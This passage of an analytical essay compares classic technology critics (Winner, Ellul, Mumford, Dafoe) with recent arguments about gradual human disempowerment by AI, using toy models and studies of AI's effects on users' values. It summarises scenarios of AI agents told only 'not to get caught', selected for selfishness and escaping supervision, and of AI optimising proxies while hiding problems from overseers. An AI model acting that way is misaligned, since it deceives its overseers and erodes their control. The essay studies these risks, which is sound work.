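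Vicarious selection makes the theory more realistic but harder to check. The minutes of that board meeting will record a belief about rivals, and a historian could reasonably say that the belief, or an ideology of growth, caused the decision. Dafoe grants that this is a real methodological problem. The belief could also be false, in which case the company gave way to a pressure that did not exist, and the cause was closer to Winner's taboo than to Dafoe's competition. The only way to tell the two causes apart is to find someone who ignored the supposed pressure and see what happened to them.

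### Japan and the British grid

Dafoe looked for such a case and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it from the early seventeenth century. Guns had been common in the civil wars before their rule, but the Tokugawa preferred a society with the samurai at the top. In Dafoe's account, they gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology.

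He overstates this a little. Lords kept guns in their armouries and farmers used guns against wild boar, so the Japanese never forgot firearms. But they largely stopped improving them while Europeans continued to, and for about two hundred years this did Japan no harm.

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demanded that Japan open to trade, demonstrated his cannon, and said he would return in a year for an answer. According to Dafoe, the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, and he said he would bring more. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government under the emperor set out to modernise and sent people abroad to learn what they could about industrial technology. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a modern war.

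Japan is an unusually clear case because a group with different technology arrived and ended its freedom to do without steam power. The Japanese did not drift into using steam, no sunk investment committed them to it, and Perry did not win them over with an offer of comfort. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan could hold out so long only because it was an island. A people on the Asian steppe would have felt the threat much sooner.

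But the same case can support the opposite conclusion. The Tokugawa policy lasted two centuries, or some eight generations, and anyone who said in 1750 that Japan had successfully refused European gunnery would have been right for another hundred years. Dafoe's theory concerns the eventual outcome, which may not be what matters most to people who live in the meantime.

Hughes also gave a less dramatic example from Britain, which at first had many small local power stations. He argued that this suited British ideas of democracy because each locality ran its own supply. The arrangement was expensive, but it survived until war made the extra cost unaffordable and Britain moved towards a national grid. Dafoe's 2015 article places the turning point in the First World War, although in the interview he said the Second. The earlier date fits better, since in 1926 Parliament set up a board to build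 the grid.

Ministers could see what Britain's old electricity system cost and changed it by law, without the country first being conquered. This is an example of vicarious selection, but it also shows the idea's weaknesses. Britain might eventually have built a grid without any war, because people want cheaper electricity in peacetime too.

### A small model

A hypothetical numerical example helps show how free choices can add up to a forced direction.

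Imagine a hundred towns of equal wealth, one of which adopts a new method. The adopters start with 1% of all wealth, so their odds, meaning their share divided by everyone else's, are 1 to 99. In each period those odds grow by a factor of 1 + s, where s is the advantage that the method gives. After t periods the odds are

(1/99) × (1 + s)^t

and the adopters hold more than half of all wealth once this number passes 1. If s is 5%, that takes about 95 periods. If s is 20%, it takes about 26.

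The overall result is the same whether the other towns adopt too or get left behind. Suppose the other ninety-nine freely choose never to adopt, and nobody overrules them. Even so, by period 95 the town that adopted has most of the wealth and most of what wealth can buy, including soldiers. Ellul is therefore right about the hundred towns as a whole, even though the constructivists are right about each one.

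Adoption also starts very slowly. With a 5% advantage, the adopters' share is only about 9% after 47 periods, half the time they need to reach a majority. An observer at that stage could reasonably conclude that the method appealed only to a minority.

If the towns agree on a tax or other rule that exactly cancels the gain, s falls to zero and the adopters' share stops changing. A weaker rule only delays the spread. Cutting the advantage from 20% to 5% moves the crossing point from period 26 to period 95, which might be worthwhile, but the adopters still win. If some towns never sign the agreement, the method can keep spreading there.

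Among other simplifications, the model keeps the advantage constant, though in practice an advantage often shrinks as others find ways to counter it. It also assumes that the hundred towns never do each other favours. So it can show that the mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in a real case. That depends entirely on s, which someone has to measure.

### The same mechanism in writing about AI

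In International Studies Quarterly (2024), Morgan MacInnes and colleagues applied this reasoning to states. They argued that competitive pressure strongly affects how far a state supports the flourishing of its people, so a technology that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it mainly helps unequal kinds of state to compete. Kulveit and colleagues cite both this article and Dafoe's in their paper on gradual disempowerment, and they quote MacInnes and colleagues' summary of life under competition: "what is effective becomes mandatory". This is very close to Ellul's picture of technique, except that what is effective stops being mandatory if competition between states slackens.

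In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, moved the argument from states to AI systems. He argued that natural selection can happen outside biology, wherever there is variation, traits carry over from one generation to the next, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions, because firms will adapt them to different jobs and copy the ones that do well.

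He illustrates this with a story he calls speculative. Companies begin by giving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, narrow jobs under careful supervision. Months pass without a mistake, so the companies drop the supervision to save money. A firm whose AI has written good advertisements for a year stops describing each campaign and asks for another one like the last. To make such loose instructions work, firms give the agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't.

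In this scenario, selection favours both the firms that hand over the most decisions, as Dafoe's theory would predict, and particular AI systems. Some firms tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell them only not to get caught. Agents that may break the law have more options, so they will tend to do better and firms will tend to copy them. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread themselves with little regard for people. An AI can be selfish in this sense without having a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people to build smarter AIs that happen to be harder to understand, since this reduces human control.

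Hendrycks's argument about firms is more convincing than his argument about selfish machines. Breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves by keeping the friendly ones, and customers who want obedient AI could have the same effect. Hendrycks answers that firms also face competition, so a firm will keep whichever AI beats its rivals. Whether he is right depends partly on what customers and regulators can detect, and it is hard to select against an agent that has been ordered not to get caught.

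In 2023, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a way technology could escape control that doesn't depend on the character of any AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote it at length. In their scenario, companies automate their operations to become faster, and they come to prefer trading with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. In time these companies form a closed loop, which Critch and Russell call a production web, and no longer have any commercial reason to look after people. People see this happening but can't agree on when to slow it down or by how much.

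The small model leaves out the preference for automated partners, which makes the advantage of automating, s, grow as more companies adopt. The first company to automate gains only from its own speed. Once half the companies are automated, a company that still waits for a human signature loses business with all of that half, so the spread speeds up. For the same reason, a rule would be least burdensome at the beginning, when hardly anyone would see a need for it.

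### Objections

Anyone can invent an advantage to explain why something survived. Biologists call such explanations just-so stories, after Kipling's tales of how the leopard got his spots. If Britain had kept its local power stations, an adaptationist could have explained their survival by saying they were hard to bomb. Dafoe concedes that broad trends aren't sufficient evidence, even ones as regular as Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, so he looked for a society that had chosen against what competition favoured. One such society can show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it decides the outcome.

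A better test would start from a prediction that could fail. If rivalry drives adoption, countries should adopt new technology faster when power is spread among several states than when one or two dominate. *Technological Change and the International System* examined two hundred years of adoption and found this pattern. Changes in the balance of power also came before changes in adoption, and governments' policies to promote technology went together with worries about foreign competition. This is considerably stronger support than any single story about Japan. But it concerns the speed of adoption, and a country that adopts a technology more slowly has not necessarily lost the freedom to refuse it.

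The history of government fits the theory less well. In *Historical Government*, Heldring (2025) reviewed how states developed and found no "evolutionary" path towards modern bureaucracy. Early governments were diverse, and some fostered order and prosperity. Innovation and frequent collapse followed. Collapse is consistent with a theory of selection, which requires failures, but if competition held states to a narrow course, their history should look more orderly.

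Wiblin objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of France doesn't lead its planning officials to approve housing. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, and that a more global culture may have loosened the constraint. He thought competition still mattered, because a claim that the country is losing ground to an adversary can push a government into reform. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, an article on the past 226 years of great-power competition, treats such rivalry as endemic to industrialised nation-states. That could be consistent with Wiblin's objection, because great-power rivalry may never go away and yet have little influence on most of what a government does, while strongly influencing the few technologies that generals care about.

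Markets present a harder problem for Dafoe's theory, because governments write the rules of economic competition. A factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river gains nothing if the fine is larger than the saving. Nineteenth-century mills got cheap labour by employing small children until Parliament restricted the practice for all mills at once. In the small model, the law sets s. An economist who says the market forced a firm to automate leaves out the tax code, labour law and the people who voted for them.

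One reply, based on Dafoe's layers, is that governments compete too. A country whose rules put it at too great a disadvantage will fall behind one with looser rules, and may eventually have to change its own. Kulveit and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. They add that the more economic value a rule prevents, the more firms stand to gain by getting around it.

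This reply applies only to rules that would seriously weaken a society against its rivals. Britain restricted child labour and remained rich, and other countries followed it. Competition limits how much a society can refuse, and for how long, but it leaves room for many refusals that do little to weaken it. Keeping AI out of courtrooms would sacrifice some speed, but a government that kept AI out of its whole economy while its rivals did not could become as vulnerable as Japan was in 1852, the year before American warships arrived to demand that it open its ports. This would probably take less than two centuries.

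## How do technical systems change the goals they were built to serve?

Winner thought that people's goals change after they adopt a technology. He called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". It would explain why most people who adopt a technology they would rather refuse no longer want to refuse it some years later. Competition can explain why they adopt it, but is worse at explaining this later change.

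Winner thought large technical systems seldom fit the usual idea of a tool, in which someone starts with an aim, picks a tool, uses it and judges the result by the original aim. His reason was that most people deal with a large system at only one point. A householder uses the electricity and an engineer keeps one part of the grid running, but neither follows the process from aim to result. If the aim changes along the way, neither is well placed to notice.

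### From reading speed to the power grid

Winner began with individuals. Speed and efficiency are sensible standards in a factory, but he argued that people who work by them all day start to apply them elsewhere. His example was the fashion for speed reading. Its teachers promised more words per minute, as if the purpose of reading were to take in information, so a reader who stopped to think about a sentence counted only as slow. Winner did not claim that this had to happen, but he found it hard to see how people could avoid it in the long run.

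Goals also become tied to particular equipment. People who want to get around come to want a car, and then to support everything a car needs. Winner remarked that he voted for the whole network of Consolidated Edison, New York's power company, every time he switched on his electric typewriter.

Winner argues that large systems tie up so much money, and depend on so many suppliers and customers, that their managers have to plan years ahead. They can plan only if they control the things they depend on, and one of those is the public's idea of what the system is for. If voters or customers can change that idea freely, it threatens the plan as much as an unreliable supplier does, so the managers have a reason to control it too. Winner hypothesized that, past a certain level of development, freely chosen purposes become "a luxury that can no longer be permitted". He often writes as if systems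 made such decisions themselves, but he stipulates that his systems include people who act and think.

### How a system secures itself

Winner listed five ways this happens. The first is control of markets, for which he relied on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. A large firm can buy up its suppliers, use its size to dictate prices, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance. Galbraith's examples included General Motors and U.S. Steel.

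Large organisations can also influence the politicians and officials who are supposed to direct them. Winner mentioned railways and oil companies, but he thought public agencies provided the best examples. One was the Army Corps of Engineers, which built many American dams and waterways and could largely write its own instructions.

An organisation that has achieved its purpose may look for a new mission. After NASA landed astronauts on the Moon, it proposed a space shuttle, a new kind of aircraft, trips to Mars and colonies among the asteroids. Winner noticed that the basic argument for every project was that the country should not let such a capable team break up.

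Firms also shape the needs they serve, mainly through advertising. Winner objected that people who say they must have an automatic garage door opener want one largely because a manufacturer needed them to. He refused to call such needs false, since these people really do want the opener.

Finally, an organisation can find a crisis to justify its work. When Congress lost interest in new weapons, Winner wrote, the Defense Department could always produce fresh intelligence of a "gap" between American forces and a rival's. Power companies combined a crisis with advertising, which Winner called double reverse adaptation. They spent millions promoting luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity, while warning of an energy shortage.

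Only two items on the list, the new missions and the manufactured needs, clearly involve a change in anyone's goals. A steel company that fixes its prices still has the same goals, although it has escaped a check that might have made it serve the public's purposes. A false "gap" changes what people believe, but they may want national security just as much as before.

Winner's examples also show organisations trying to secure themselves more often than succeeding. He listed the American supersonic airliner and the anti-missile programme alongside NASA, but Congress had stopped paying for the airliner in 1971, and the army shut down its only anti-missile base in 1976. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% a decade later. Winner acknowledged that the five patterns are not universal. He suggested measuring how much of the federal budget or of consumers'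 spending followed his model and how much followed the ordinary one, but he did not do it. So he based his prediction that reverse adaptation would become more important on a collection of cases, without counting the failures.

### Goodhart's law and the missing row

Reverse adaptation is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking a goal once people turn the measure into a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In general, people use a metric to improve a system, then optimize for the metric so heavily that further gains on it are useless or harmful.

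A hospital that wants healthier patients might measure its progress by waiting times. It might score health and waiting times out of 100, with higher scores being better.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-time score | 60 | 95 | +35 |
| Patients' health | 80 | 70 | −10 |

Under Goodhart's law, the board still has both rows of the table. It wanted better health, and anyone who reads the table can see that health got worse and the policy failed. Under reverse adaptation, the hospital has come to define health as prompt treatment. Nobody collects the data for the second row any more, and the first row is now labelled "health". The record shows a gain of 35 points, and the managers sincerely believe that they have done well.

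The redefinition doesn't have to be complete. Suppose the board judges the hospital by a weighted average that gives waiting times a weight of w and health the rest. The overall change is then

35w − 10(1 − w)

which is positive whenever w is more than 10/45, or about 22%. A board could give health three-quarters of the weight and still record an improvement. (This treats a point on one scale as worth a point on the other, which is another choice somebody has to make.)

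One of Winner's cases was arguably still at the Goodhart stage. American high-school students spent much of their time practising for the College Board's multiple-choice entrance tests, and their writing seemed to be getting worse. But this worried people, and an official of the testing organisation said teachers feared that schools would stop valuing writing unless the tests required it. The College Board added a compulsory essay to its main test in 2005, but made it optional in 2016. Reverse adaptation would have been complete only if everyone had come to equate being educated with getting a high multiple-choice score.

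### Getting what we can measure

In his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning could cause a slow catastrophe by making people much better at reaching goals they can measure. Reported crime, for example, is easier to reduce than actual crime. Similarly, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is not enough to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help has succeeded.

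Institutions already favour measurable goals. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because it can search a vast number of strategies for those that score well. Human reasoning and discussion about the future now do a lot to steer society, but they would become weak in comparison. Firms and governments would keep using proxies such as profit, which would gradually diverge from what people care about. He added that none of these concerns was new.

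Most of this is Goodhart's law on a very large scale, since the people in Christiano's story still want what the measures were meant to track. But some of his measures are people's reports of their own state of mind, such as how satisfied they are with life or how certain they feel. A system can raise those scores by changing the people who give them. Their standards then change along with the scores, which is very close to what Winner described.

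In the discussion below the essay, Christiano added that developers might train AI systems to do whatever leads to videos that people rate as acceptable. He thought that by the time things had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the facts that revealed the problem would be too complicated for people to understand.

Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that such a halfway state would last. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and to reverse damage such as social media feeds designed to maximise clicks. This is a good reply if people still regard the feeds as damage, but people whose idea of a good evening has become what the feed provides would see no damage to reverse.

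In the fourth step of their argument, Kulveit and colleagues make the related claim that AI may follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people did. Applied to Winner's list, this would mean more persuasive advertising, better lobbying and a more convincing "gap". Their claim differs from Winner's because the trouble they anticipate could arise even if everyone's goals stay fixed, though both processes could easily happen together.

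Winner's idea also exposes a weakness in how Kulveit and colleagues define "aligned". They use the word to mean satisfying what people want, so an economy that shaped people's wants to match whatever it could most easily produce would count as very well aligned. They do warn that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, but their definition cannot distinguish between satisfying people's wants and changing those wants to fit the system.

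### Does using AI change what people want?

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a short conversation with an AI model changes which values people put first. The researchers gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, one after another. In one, a man has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner prefers to live. After each dilemma, the participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

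Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three groups of 50 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions not to promote any values or recommend a decision. A fourth group read a fixed, AI-written text instead. Compared with that group, people who talked to a model shifted from social towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The direction of the shift was much the same with all three models.

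By the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the difference had almost vanished. So the study is evidence that an apparently neutral conversation can shift someone's values during a decision, but not that it changes them permanently. Conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, and the extra time might account for some of the shift. Nobody knows whether the effects of hundreds of such conversations would accumulate.

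*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a human or both.

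The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among people who had discussed personal matters, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while among those who had discussed only impersonal ones it fell from 20.2% to 19.0%. Since the topics were randomly assigned, the personal conversations probably caused much of the difference. However, some of the 2,539 people who enrolled didn't keep up the daily task for the full month, and those who did may have liked talking to ChatGPT more. The study also measured only stated preferences and didn't track whom people later confided in.

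Shi and colleagues found a similar effect after a single five-minute chat. In two laboratory experiments, 70.1% of the people assigned to chat with an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human stranger. The effect also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human.

### Learning or capture?

An obvious objection to Winner is that people have always changed their goals when new means appeared, and there may be nothing wrong with that. Someone who gets their first good glasses may take up birdwatching, and nobody would say their goals had been corrupted. The participants who switched to AI may have found that it was better than they expected. Shi and colleagues' laboratory results support this, because people rated AI's emotional support much more highly after trying it than before.

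Winner conceded that needs always depend on what is available, but argued that firms now stimulate wants far more deliberately than anyone did in the past. This is true, but deliberately creating a want can also benefit people. Public health campaigns, for example, try to make people want vaccines, and most people are better off for it.

A more useful test is whether people can justify the new goal by something they cared about before. The birdwatcher can say they always liked being outdoors, but someone pacing the kitchen at midnight to raise their step count can point only to the watch. This test is too strict by itself, because some of the best things people learn to value, such as a kind of music they once hated, have little to do with their earlier goals.

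It also matters who controls the evidence about what people have given up. Winner pointed out that a power company may hold nearly all the information about a shortage. Outsiders can agree there is one, but they can't easily ask what kind it is or what else might solve it. To learn, people need the old standard to remain available so that they can compare and change their minds. Shi and colleagues asked participants about emotional support, judgement, confidentiality and advice. An AI can do well on all four, but none of them covers what happens to a friendship when one friend stops confiding in the other. The researchers say future work should look at people's relationships.

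Asking users whether they feel in control is a limited test of whether a technology has changed their goals. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study, found that the experience people reported most often was a stronger ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. This finding is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Winner and deserves weight. But people whose goals had shifted to suit the technology would say the same, because they would be judging by the new goals.

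Taking the technology away for a while avoids part of this problem. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment on 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers paid them to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. Those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time with other people. Since 84.4% of the participants had mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, few of them seem to have intended to replace company with software. However, the study included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so it may have missed the most attached users.

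Even this method would fail in the town that lost its bus. A family there would be miserable if they gave up their car for two weeks. That would prove they depended on the car, but not that they had ever wanted to. To find out whether they had, somebody would also have to bring back the bus.

The hospital is an easier case. Someone who doesn't depend on its waiting-time score could keep counting how many patients recover and publish that number beside the waiting times. If patients saw both numbers and still preferred the shorter wait, the hospital would have learned something about what they want. If they were horrified, that would show that the hospital had put shorter waits in place of its original goal of helping patients recover.

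## Did the critics foresee a loss of control with nobody in command?

The hospital at least has a board that could act on the number of recoveries if somebody published it. Winner doubted that the largest technical systems have anyone who could act in this way. Kulveit and colleagues also describe people losing control without anyone else taking it. The old and new arguments sound most alike on this point, though they often give different reasons for the loss of control.

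### "What governs?"

People who study political power usually ask who governs. Winner thought this question mattered but directed attention only to people and groups, so he proposed also asking "What governs?" He wanted to know whether an advanced technological society has requirements that settle most decisions regardless of who is in office. If it does, there will still be presidents and managers, but in a sense "no persons or groups rule at all". A new head of a power company, for example, can change the logo but must keep the voltage steady and order fuel for the winter, just as the last one did.

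Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about AI. They argue that humans could lose influence simply because people and institutions follow their own local incentives, without "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". On both accounts, replacing the people at the top would change little.

Winner devoted a chapter to complexity as one cause of lost control. He argued that knowledge grows faster than anyone can absorb it, so each person understands a shrinking fraction of what they depend on and has to take the rest on faith. He called complexity manifest when the many parts and connections are visible but nobody can follow them all. Electronics adds concealed complexity, because work that clerks once did with forms and phone calls now happens inside a machine. If a bank wrongly freezes someone's account, the branch staff may be unable to explain why.

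The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that officials don't need to understand the whole system. If they change things in small steps, and every important interest has an agency looking after it, bargaining between the agencies should produce a sensible result. Winner saw this as a version of Adam Smith's invisible hand, and asked what would happen if the hand should "lose its touch" because society became too complicated or changed too fast. His example was the modern city, where systems each introduced as an improvement had together caused about as much trouble as benefit.

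His other evidence came from war. In 1966 American defence analysts found that bombing North Vietnam had no measurable direct effect on its ability to support the fighting in the South. The military had counted wrecked bridges and railways, but it assessed the bombing and the ground war separately, so the count could not show whether the policy was working. In August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered mobilisation and then tried to turn his army away from France. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him it could not be done. A single army corps needed 6,010 railway cars, and the arrangements had taken a year to prepare.

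Winner also worried that large organisations leave nobody responsible. Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps, argued at his trial in 1961 that he was only a small cog. Lawyers for Lieutenant William Calley made a similar argument about the massacre at My Lai. Winner wrote that everyone was safe "except the victims", because the people closest to the killing blamed the system above them, while their superiors said they had not known what was happening in the field.

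These cases are weaker evidence for a system without a commander than Winner suggests. The historian Barbara Tuchman, his source for the story about the Kaiser, pointed to evidence that the army could have halted the plan. If so, Wilhelm lost control because he believed his general. Eichmann's excuse shows how someone can disown a crime, but the Nazi leadership had ordered the genocide and was certainly in charge. Earlier in the book, Winner also asked whether the owners of large firms still set tacit limits on what their experts can do, which would mean that somebody does govern, but he said he could not settle the question.

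Winner anticipated that people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it, and he identified complexity as a contributing cause. But his chapter on complexity leaves out what Kulveit and colleagues consider the main cause, which is that institutions stop needing people. If every company and ministry could explain all its decisions in plain language, most of the complexity that worried Winner would disappear, and people might begin to direct these systems again. For Kulveit and colleagues, the main problem would remain, because people could understand exactly why a firm had stopped hiring them and still have no way to influence it. They do expect complexity to make things worse, for instance if AI writes laws that citizens can't follow without AI to help them.

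### Mistakes that nobody corrects

In *The Technological System* (1980; French original 1977), Ellul argued that technology as a whole lacks feedback, by which he meant a mechanism that detects a bad result and corrects the process at its source. A thermostat does this when it turns off the boiler in an overheated room. Opening a window also cools the room, but the boiler keeps burning. Ellul called the second kind of response compensation, and thought it was the only kind the technological system produced by itself.

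Housing was one of his examples. Builders had spent twenty years putting up the most economical kind, and kept doing so after people could see that it was socially and psychologically disastrous. He also mentioned the supersonic airliner Concorde, which people felt they had to finish even once they knew it was a mistake.

Ellul blamed this on the kind of information that technical processes take in. A housing programme records its costs and output but not the damage it does to family life, which may be hard to measure at all. Computers could collect some of the missing data, but a person would still have to notice the harm and revisit the original decision in light of it. Correction could therefore come only from people putting pressure on the system from outside. He doubted that they would do so, because they live within the system and tend to judge by its standards.

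He thought technology could probably deal with some of the problems it causes, such as unemployment or pollution, and would grow by doing so. But other problems, such as the system's ever-increasing complexity, would require people to go back and change how the whole system works, and he saw no technical solution for those.

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken several of the ways people can now correct institutions. Strikers lose leverage once their employer can replace them with AI. A boycott matters less when consumers hold a smaller share of the money. Voters may still elect politicians, but those politicians may rely on AI to draft laws and even to understand them. Governments could use AI to predict protests and stop them early, and an automated army has no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. They write that the process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction".

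So Ellul thought feedback was already missing in 1977, while Kulveit and colleagues think it works to some extent and could fail. A simple hypothetical model makes the difference clearer. Suppose an institution drifts one unit further from what people want each year, and people correct a fraction k of the accumulated error. The error stops growing when a year's correction equals a year's drift, which happens at

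1/k

If people correct half of the error each year, it settles at 2 units, and if they correct only a tenth, it settles at 10. In Ellul's account people correct none of it, so the error grows forever. In the newer account they correct some of it today, but AI is reducing that share. The newer premise is more plausible, because governments have since made corrections at the source, for example by taking lead out of petrol.

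The causes differ too. Ellul's technical processes fail to take in outside information, whereas the institutions in the newer argument may have the information but no reason to act on it. A housing ministry could know how miserable its tenants are and still ignore them. His claim about feedback therefore fails the test of same cause and same effect. But he supplied a premise that the newer argument needs, that correction has to come from people outside the technical process. If he was right, anything that weakens those people also weakens correction.

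### Why repairing one part may not be enough

Ellul thought technologies were hard to change partly because they depend on one another. James Watt's steam engine, for example, needed John Wilkinson's boring machine to make a cylinder that fitted its piston tightly. Some machines that African countries received as gifts sat unused in sheds. Ellul thought this was mainly because the machines required a whole way of organising work and family life that those countries did not have, rather than because people lacked skill. Earlier technological choices also constrain later ones. Hughes's technological momentum only makes a large system hard to redirect, but Ellul wrote that once a society has taken a technological course, it is "materially impossible to either stop, choose a different route, or go back".

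Kulveit and colleagues describe links between the economy, the state and culture. A natural objection to their argument is that these systems keep each other in check. For example, if companies mistreat people, voters can elect a government that regulates those companies. But the links don't inherently favour what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues reply that they can also do harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

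The model can include this. Suppose there are three institutions, and every year each one picks up extra error equal to a tenth of the error in each of the other two. The error in each now settles at 1/(k − 0.2), provided k is above 0.2.

| Share of error that people correct each year | Error without links | Error with links |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 20% | 5 | No limit |

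With these links, people can lose control of all three institutions even if they correct a fifth of the error in each one every year. If the institutions instead reduced each other's errors by the same amount, as checks and balances should, the figure in the first row would fall from 2 to about 1.4. The result depends heavily on whether the links spread errors or reduce them, and nobody has measured that for a real society.

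Kulveit and colleagues also warn that repairing one system can shift the burden to another. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could buy food again, but they would depend more on the state. The government would need its citizens to be productive and cooperative much less than when it lived on taxes from their work, and it could threaten to stop paying them.

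The same thing can happen with other repairs. A government that protects people from manipulative AI-made media gains power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct power over the government would limit that power, but then whoever shapes public opinion would have more influence over the government.

Ellul quoted a similar observation by the environmentalist Edward Goldsmith that once a country relies on purification plants to keep its rivers clean, it has to keep them running. This repair also creates a new dependence, but it doesn't give the plant any bargaining power. Mumford's bribe of material comfort is closer to the danger of a government that pays everyone's income.

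Ellul anticipated the newer argument's prediction that people will struggle to repair one part alone, but he gave a different reason for it. His techniques need each other in order to work, while the institutions in the newer argument influence each other through money, law and opinion. No government can change a steam engine's need for a well-made cylinder, but it can ban corporate donations to politicians. The newer links should therefore be easier to cut, at least until the companies have enough influence to prevent the ban.

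### Collapse is a different danger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to disaster, which is easy to confuse with gradual disempowerment. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Writers on existential risk from AI had usually imagined a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms could gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

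Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock can spread from one system to the next, much as the failure of one power station can overload others.

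In the collapse that Kasirzadeh fears, the institutions stop working. Under gradual disempowerment they may work better than ever, with fast growth and little crime, while people lose their say in what the institutions do. People could also lose influence without a final shock, and the early stages could easily look like success. The remedies differ too, since backup generators and food reserves would make a collapse less likely but would not give anyone more influence. Even in an automated economy that never broke down, people could have no power at all.

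Winner's chapter on complexity is in some ways closer to Kasirzadeh than to Kulveit and colleagues. Like Kasirzadeh, Winner worried about connections that nobody fully understands, and he warned that some unnoticed lapse of control in a military system might be "the one that finishes the story". But he was thinking of a single fault, such as one that starts a nuclear war by accident. He did not describe years of smaller harms that leave a society unable to withstand a shock, so he anticipated only part of Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

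Kulveit and colleagues point out that systems that failed to meet basic human needs have eventually collapsed, because they relied on people to run them. Those collapses, though grim, also protected people. A system that ran on AI could fail people just as badly and keep running.

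## Does a system's need for people protect them?

Pickers in a parcel warehouse walk wherever a handset sends them, and Mumford would have objected that this work makes them parts of a machine. If the firm replaces the pickers with robots, his objection no longer applies. For Kulveit and colleagues, the danger begins at this point, because the firm no longer needs pickers. Before, it could do without any one of them, but it needed them as a group and so had to pay them enough to turn up.

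The two literatures differ mainly on whether being needed protects people. Mumford thought that being a part of the machine was itself the harm. *The Myth of the Machine* calls the weight of the megamachine the chief burden of civilisation, because it turned daily work into a punishment and reduced the satisfactions that hunters, farmers and herdsmen had found in theirs. People can suffer this harm even when an institution badly needs them. A hospital that buys AI scribes still needs its doctors, but Brosnahan warns that it may use the time saved to make them see more patients. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with what people can get in return for being needed.

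### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply the coffee mostly because they are paid to, and the customer can afford it mostly because they are paid for their work too. Firms make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money. If AI did the work, wages would no longer supply most of that money, and firms would have less reason to make what former workers wanted.

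In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over every task. Workers' position could also weaken before AI replaces them. If a firm expects AI to do its accounts in five years, it has little reason to train accountants, and students have little reason to study accountancy. The resulting shortage of accountants makes automation more attractive.

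Governments need people as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their citizens for money and military service. A state funded by taxes on skilled work benefits from educating its people. On this account, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in schooling and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies about two generations later. Taxation also depends on most people paying without being forced. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, a government would lose much less when its citizens were poor, uneducated or uncooperative.

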